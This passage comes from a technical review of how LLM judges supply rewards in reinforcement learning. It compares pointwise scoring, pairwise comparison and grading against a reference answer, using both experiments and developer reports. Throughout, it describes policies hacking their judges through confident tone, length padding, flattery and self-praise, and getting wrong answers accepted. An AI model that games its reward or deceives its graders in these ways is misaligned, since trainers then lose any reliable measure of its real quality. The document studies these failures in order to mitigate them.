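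| Judge reward added to the answer check | Average accuracy after training on mathematics | Average accuracy after training on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 53.0 |
| Pointwise score | 52.8 | 47.8 |
| Comparison with siblings | 53.4 | 49.9 |
| Pairwise comparison, judge sees a worked solution | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| Comparison with answers written from a hint | 55.5 | 55.4 |

Adding either a pointwise score or a sibling comparison made the policy less accurate than using no judge, but the comparison reduced accuracy less. The two formats differed by 0.6 points in mathematics, which could be noise, and by 2.1 points in medicine.

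This doesn't refute Kenton and colleagues' result. The answer check was always part of the reward, so a policy could not get full reward by persuading the judge to accept a wrong answer. Lin and colleagues also measured final accuracy rather than the speed of hacking. In their experiments, small pointwise judges were sometimes barely better than chance at recognizing good reasoning, which made them easy for a pairwise judge to beat.

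The last row shows how much the choice of rival matters. The judge compared each correct solution with solutions that the same policy wrote after seeing the final answer in its prompt. Those rivals tend to contain invented reasoning, so the most obvious difference is usually the one the trainer cares about. They are in effect renewed baseline answers, chosen for a known flaw instead of for their strength. A solution earned the extra reward if it won more than half of its comparisons. This method beat sibling comparison by 2.1 points on mathematics and 5.5 on medicine.

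Giving the pairwise judge a worked solution recovered most of the lost accuracy in medicine but did not help in mathematics. Each condition was run only once, which is too little evidence to explain the difference.

### What predicts how deeply a policy hacks its judge

If the judge's errors cause the damage, the judge's quality should matter a great deal. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics with 12 pairings of policy and judge, using two policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and eight judges of 0.6 to 8 billion. Every judge was pointwise and had no reference answer. It read one solution and judged whether the final answer was correct, answering yes or no. The reward, between 0 and 1, was based on the judge's relative probabilities for "yes" and "no".

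Judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings. The table shows the seven pairings with the smaller policy, whose accuracy was 33 percent before training.

| Judge | Ranks right above wrong, before training | Answers accepted, before and after | Accuracy after 150 steps | Depth of hacking |
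|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 84% | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 76% | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 83% | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 76% | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |

The depth is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before training, and 1 if it accepts them all. Across the 12 pairings, depth had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's initial ability to rank a correct answer above a wrong one. The 95 percent interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14 and is probably too narrow, because several pairings share a judge or a policy. Within each model family, the larger judge held up better, but size alone did not guarantee that a judge would hold up, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters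 show.

Wang's finding seems to contradict that of Liu and colleagues, whose more accurate judges were no safer. But Liu's judges were all trained on the gold judge's scores, while Wang used ordinary models without further training. Wang limits the finding to such models, citing other work in which accurate mathematics judges still failed, especially after fine-tuning.

It is less clear what determines how soon hacking sets in. Kenton and colleagues write that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy, which suggests that the gap between them matters. Wang chose pairings to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge itself. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was further ahead of the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter one was of the larger policy, yet hacking set in 2.6 to 3.5 times sooner with the 3-billion-parameter judge, depending on the threshold.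 This is evidence against the gap setting the speed, but 12 pairings are too few to settle the question, and only one judge was smaller than its policy.

The hacked answers look like ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the result. Of 220 wrong answers that judges had accepted, the first error was a faulty plan in 127 and an arithmetic slip in 54. The accepted answers weren't padded either, and in 11 of the 12 pairings they were shorter than the wrong answers that judges rejected.

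A judge with the reference answer would only have had to compare 31 with 41. Wang ran a version of that experiment, using the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, while the smaller policy's rose by 2.2, which is within the noise. The judges may therefore have had little to do with the smaller policy's failure to improve when they provided the reward.

Even scoring against an answer key can give misleading results if the trainer scores the wrong samples. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the accuracy of the larger policy's randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but the accuracy of its most likely answers rose by only 3.5 points, which is within the noise. The policy had mostly learned to give its usual answer more often.

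*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, by Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), provides some indirect evidence that reference answers reduce reward hacking. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward was based only on the form of the response and favored refusals. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A large judge that was not used in training classified 42.6 percent of the smallest model's answers as reward hacking under the first reward and 25.5 percent under the second. For the largest model, the figures were 18.3 and 11.9 percent. But both rewards were fixed rules rather than judges, and the first strongly encouraged refusing everything, so the comparison overstates the benefit of a reference.

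### Does a lasting signal mean lasting pressure?

Several studies report that policies improve more when the judge compares answers to the same prompt than when it scores each answer separately. These studies mostly relied on other language models to measure the improvement. Kenton and colleagues found that training on comparisons also led to faster reward hacking. Both findings can be true, because a reward that keeps distinguishing between answers also keeps pushing the policy toward answers the judge wrongly favors.

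Suppose a judge's score depends on quality and, slightly, on a confident tone, and that the two vary independently. Early in training, the answers to a prompt differ a lot in quality, with a standard deviation of 3 points, while tone shifts the score with a standard deviation of 1. The score then correlates 0.95 with quality and 0.32 with tone. Later, the standard deviation of quality has dropped to 0.5, and the score correlates 0.45 with quality and 0.89 with tone. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in both cases, so the update is as large as before but mostly trains the policy to sound confident.

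By then, a judge that scores in whole numbers would give most of these answers the same score, so the policy would stop both learning and drifting. Saturation is therefore a nuisance if the trainer trusts the judge, but otherwise it offers crude protection against drift.

If this is right, the risk of hacking comes from how finely the reward separates answers, not from showing the judge two answers at once, so expected scores should be risky too. Liu and colleagues used expected scores in their pointwise runs, Wang used a similarly fine reward, and policies hacked the judges in both studies. Tied scores don't reliably prevent hacking, because a policy can find a large error before its scores begin to tie. In the translation experiment by Yang and colleagues, the pointwise judge printed its scores and the reward leveled off early, but the policy had already learned to answer in the wrong language.

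Wang has the most direct evidence for this mechanism. Before training, Wang measured how much of the variation in a judge's scores for answers to the same problem was unrelated to correctness. Across eight pairings, this share had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the depth of hacking, compared with 0.76 for the judge's ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The result fits the explanation but calls for caution, because Wang screened eight candidate predictors on only eight pairings, and this one failed a check that left out the Llama judge. Another candidate, also with a correlation of 0.95, predicted hacking less well than ranking ability did when Wang tested it on new judges.

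Yu's simulated control tasks support the claim that comparison does no harm when the verdicts are right. Yu trained policies either on the simulator's true scores or on true comparisons of those scores, with ten runs of each. The two methods did not differ significantly on four tasks, but only the moon lander results were consistent enough to establish that they were equivalent to within 10 percent. Far fewer flights landed when the policy was trained on an LLM judge's rankings. Yu did not train a lander on that judge's separate scores, so the study can't show whether those would have done better or worse.

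The explanation may also account for why the reported gains come mainly from open-ended writing. Stories and research reports can keep improving in ways a judge can see, so differences in quality may dominate for a long time. But the gold measure for such writing is usually another judge, and that can fail badly, as it did with Liu and colleagues' policy. Most of the gains reported for sibling comparison are a few points, far smaller than that policy's jump to the level of o3, but they could still come partly from persuading the judge.

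Kenton and colleagues' pairwise policy may have followed the same path as the pointwise one but faster, reaching the same peak accuracy sooner. A trainer could then get the same result by stopping earlier. Or the pairwise policy's accuracy may have started to fall before reaching that peak, in which case no stopping point would be as good. Plotting accuracy against distance from the starting policy, instead of against training steps, would distinguish these cases. Wang did this for one pair of cells and found that the weaker judge failed after 5 to 7 units of KL divergence and the stronger one after about 14 to 16, so the difference there was more than speed.

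A proper test would train the same starting policy with the same judge on problems with known answers, changing only the judging format. It would compare at least four formats: printed scores, expected scores averaged over repeated judgments, sibling win rates, and grading against a reference answer. Each format would use the same number of judgments per answer and be tested in several runs. If finer-grained rewards speed up hacking, the policy should hack expected scores about as fast as win rates, and printed scores more slowly. If showing the judge two answers together speeds it up, the policy should hack win rates faster than either kind of score.

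Another version of the experiment would test the mechanism directly by using the answer key to discard every comparison between two right answers or two wrong ones, since only style can decide those pairs. If the pairwise policy then hacks the judge no faster than the pointwise one, those pairs were responsible for the difference.

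## What developers report about the formats they use

Most of the training experiments so far used policies with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of much larger models also train on judges' verdicts, and some describe those judges in technical reports. These reports are good evidence that a format was workable at scale, but they provide little evidence that another format would have done worse, because developers rarely train the same model twice to compare formats.

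Developers choose a format mainly based on the task. When an answer can be checked, the judge usually gets a reference answer. For open-ended writing, most of the developers below had the judge compare two answers. For long agent tasks, where a model searches the web or repairs software over many steps, developers rely on automatic checks and have begun to add judges.

### Matching a known answer

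According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used fixed rules wherever it could because a policy can't easily manipulate them. When the known answer was free-form text, a reward model checked whether the policy's answer matched it.

Alibaba's Qwen team did much the same a few months later. Its general reinforcement learning covered more than 20 tasks, and for some of them an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored each answer against a reference answer. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says the team did this because rules can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, but it doesn't give the scoring scale. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had the same problem with rules and used a judge that graded agreement with the known answer on five levels (*MiniMax-M1*, 2025).

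ByteDance gives the most detail about this kind of judge in *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025). Its first verifier read the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returned yes if it judged the two answers equivalent. It was inconsistent when the same number was written in different ways, such as 2¹⁹ and 524288. ByteDance then trained a second verifier to reason before deciding. On 456 hand-labeled cases, the first verifier was right 82.7 percent of the time (about 79 mistakes) and the second was right 99.3 percent of the time (about 3 mistakes).

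ByteDance picked those cases because the simpler verifier handled them unreliably, so the gap overstates the difference on typical cases. The simpler verifier was more than 98 percent accurate on the training examples. But a policy can learn to exploit the remaining errors, and ByteDance states that the reasoning verifier makes such hacking harder, though it requires considerably more computing. It doesn't report how much hacking occurred with either verifier.

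That claim doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy fooled a judge that reasoned. Their judge had to decide whether a solution was correct without knowing the answer, which leaves much more room for persuasion than deciding whether two answers are equivalent, as ByteDance's verifier did.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a rare comparison from actual training. Over 450 steps on an internal StepFun model, checking science and mathematics answers with a model gave results 2.0 percent better on average than checking them with a standard rule-based checker. This supports the complaint about rules, but it compares ways of checking an answer, not judging formats.

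Proofs are harder to check this way, because two correct proofs of the same theorem may have little in common. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how NVIDIA trained a Nemotron model on 9,597 proof problems, with 16 attempts at each. The run largely followed the reward design of DeepSeekMath-V2, an earlier proof-writing model, but dropped the part that rewards self-analysis. The training reward and the results on an evaluation set rose together, with GPT-5.5 as the grader. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern while their policy was learning to deceive both judges.

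### Open-ended answers and their rivals

The developers' choices differ more on tasks that have no known answer to match. DeepSeek's reward model judged creative writing from the question and a single answer. The Qwen team used a reward model trained on human preferences, which also scored answers one at a time. ByteDance switched to a pairwise judge and used its probability of "yes" or "no" as the reward, but did not explain where the second answer came from.

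MiniMax compared each of the policy's answers with one that other models had written in advance. The reward was 1 if the policy's answer was better, 0 if it was similar and −1 if it was worse. MiniMax calls the prewritten answer a "reference answer", but it served as a baseline, since the policy was rewarded for beating it.

Allowing a draw makes the reward slightly more fine-grained. In the marathon example, the stored plan is only a little worse than plan C. A judge that has to pick a winner gives the four plans rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. A judge that can call a draw might give 1, 1, 0 and −1, which also separates C from the two better plans. Allowing draws can also keep the judge from having to guess when two answers are about equally good.

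StepFun also compared answers with a fixed reference, but its judge generated reasoning about the pair and then a confidence score for the policy's answer winning. StepFun converted this score into a Bradley–Terry win probability, so an answer with a 95 percent chance of winning receives a higher reward than one with a 75 percent chance, whereas MiniMax's reward could be 1 for both.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, ranked its own answers to the same prompt by comparing them in pairs, using written criteria. The company calls this a "self-critique rubric reward" in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its report on the next model.

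| Model | Answers that can be checked | Open-ended answers | Reward for open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rules, or a model that matches the answer to a key | Pointwise | Score |
| Seed1.5-Thinking | Yes-or-no match to a key | Pairwise, origin of the rival not given | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| Qwen3 | Rules, or a score against a key | Pointwise | Score |
| MiniMax-M1 | Rules, or five grades of agreement with a key | Pairwise, against a selected baseline | −1, 0 or 1 |
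| Kimi K2 | Mostly rules and software tests | Pairwise, against siblings | Based on a ranking |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Rules, or a model as checker | Pairwise, against a fixed baseline | Win probability from 0 to 1 |

Four of the six developers chose comparison for open-ended tasks, but only ByteDance reports results to support that choice, and it gives no figures. It says the pairwise judge made training more stable than a conventional reward model did, especially when a run mixed open-ended and checkable prompts. ByteDance argues that seeing both answers keeps the judge from focusing on irrelevant details. But Tripathi and colleagues found that distracting features changed pairwise preferences about four times as often as they changed separate scores.

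ByteDance's other explanation is more convincing. A conventional reward model sometimes gives extreme scores, while a probability always lies between 0 and 1, close to the scale of a yes-or-no verifier. The scale matters because ByteDance used PPO, which credits an answer for exceeding its predicted reward and does not rescale the rewards for each prompt. If an essay scores 8 points more than predicted and a correct mathematics answer scores 1 point more, the essay has eight times as much influence on the update.

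If that is the reason, the benefit came from limiting the reward, not from comparing answers. Passing a conventional model's scores through a sigmoid, as Fu and colleagues did, might have worked as well. The benefit should also be smaller under GRPO, which already puts the rewards for every group of answers on the same scale.

### Choosing prompts that still separate answers

Few of these developers discuss saturation by name, but several describe removing prompts the policy can no longer learn from. For open-ended prompts, ByteDance had its starting model write several answers to each, scored them with a reward model and dropped the prompts whose answers got similar scores. For prompts with checkable answers, it also dropped those the policy always or never got right during training.

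MiniMax kept a mathematics problem only if a strong model solved it in some but fewer than 90 percent of its attempts. When MiniMax later allowed the policy to write longer answers, it used the partly trained policy to find and remove problems that had become easy, which a filter applied only before training can't do.

ByteDance's other filter removed open-ended prompts on which the reward had risen past a threshold during training of an earlier model, Doubao 1.5 Pro. Separate experiments had shown that continuing to optimize such prompts made the policy stop exploring too early and lowered its performance. ByteDance considers these prompts too simple or too common in the data. The earlier policy may also have found an easy way to get high scores from the reward model on some of them, in which case the filter would also reduce reward hacking.

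MiniMax chose its baselines with a Swiss-round tournament, in which answers keep meeting others with similar records and none is eliminated. This probably yields baselines that are hard to beat, but MiniMax kept them fixed once chosen, as StepFun did with its own. Mathematically, a reward based on fixed baselines should flatten when the policy wins nearly every time. MiniMax doesn't report the policy's win rate against the baselines, so readers can't tell how close training came to that point.

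### Longer answers, flattery and self-praise

MiniMax gives the clearest account of reward hacking in these reports. It found that its judges preferred longer answers even when a shorter one was better. Before reinforcement learning, it tried to remove this bias by varying the length and quality of the judges' training examples, adding examples designed to expose the judges' weaknesses, and changing the judge architecture. These measures often failed once reinforcement learning began.

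MiniMax had also tested its judge on fixed answers. For checkable questions, it had the judge pick the best of several answers and compared its success with how often at least one of them was correct. This is a harder test than ordinary pairs, because every wrong answer is a chance to fool the judge, but it still explores much less than training does. Picking the best of $N$ answers moves a policy from its starting point by a KL divergence of at most

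$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Choosing the best of 16 answers produces a KL divergence from the original model of about 1.8 nats. In Wang's mathematics runs, the weaker of two judges failed at 5 to 7 nats and the stronger at about 14 to 16. Reaching even 5 would require choosing the best of roughly 400 answers. Those runs used other models and tasks, so the numbers are only a rough guide, but they suggest why a judge can pass a best-of-16 test and still fail in training.

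MiniMax's fix was to monitor answer length during training and recalibrate the judge immediately if answers grew longer without getting better at the task. It also limited and normalized rewards to reduce the effect of extreme values. MiniMax doesn't say in the report how often the judge needed recalibrating, or how the team handled the harder problem of recognizing real improvement in open-ended writing.

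This experience is evidence against relying on coarse rewards to prevent padding. When the reward has only three possible values, padding an answer that already beats the baseline gains nothing, but the policy can still earn reward by padding answers that would otherwise lose or draw.

Moonshot AI controls answer length without a judge, using a method that works only when correct answers are known. It sets a length budget for each problem based on the policy's own correct answers. In alternating phases of training, an answer over the budget gets no reward, provided the policy already solves that problem often enough. In a test on Kimi K2 Thinking, this shortened answers by 25 to 30 percent with almost no loss in performance. It can also restore a training signal on problems the policy has mastered, because eight correct answers in a group no longer all get the same reward if some are too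 long.

Moonshot AI wrote rules against particular tricks in Kimi K2's open-ended answers. An answer could not begin by complimenting the user or the question, and it could not explain why it was good. The second rule addresses the kind of self-commentary that also appeared in *Writing-Zero*.

The criteria also discouraged disclaimers and favored a single clear answer. Moonshot AI acknowledges that these rules may make the model sound more certain than it should.

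To make its reward model more robust, DeepSeek trained it on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward, which it says reduces the risk of reward hacking on some tasks. Kimi K2 continued to learn as a judge during training, using its latest answers to problems with known solutions. This keeps the judge's training data close to the policy's current output. It is less clear whether learning to recognize correct solutions also makes the judge less likely to overrate showy essays.

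### Adding a judge to long agent tasks

Long agent tasks often have results that software can check. MiniMax gave its policy a positive reward when a repaired program passed all the relevant tests, and a zero or negative reward if the repair failed. StepFun used a language model to grade search tasks by whether the answer contained the right entities, such as people or places. Both methods check the result but don't measure most of what would make it pleasant to use.

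In Kimi K2.5, Moonshot AI extended its judges beyond chat to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts. The judges rate qualities such as the level of detail, the look of an artifact and how strictly the agent followed instructions. They supplement the automatic checks and give fine-grained evaluations instead of a yes or no. The report's description of the reward doesn't include the scale or whether the judge sees one answer or two. Moonshot AI again used reinforcement learning on general, coding and agent tasks for the successor, *Kimi K3* (2026).

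To limit reward hacking, Moonshot AI uses several alternative sets of criteria for different kinds of task. A policy that learns to exploit the wording of one set gains less when it is judged by another. But if the same model applies every set, the policy can still exploit that model's biases under any of them.

Automatic tests offer stronger protection, but once every attempt passes, they no longer separate the answers, and the judge's score alone determines which attempt is reinforced. Suppose eight programs all pass and earn 1 point each, and the judge adds between 0 and 0.1 for style. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would turn those small differences into a full-sized update. Kimi K2.5's algorithm subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide, so no program's advantage could exceed 0.1, and the judge's effect on the update would stay small.
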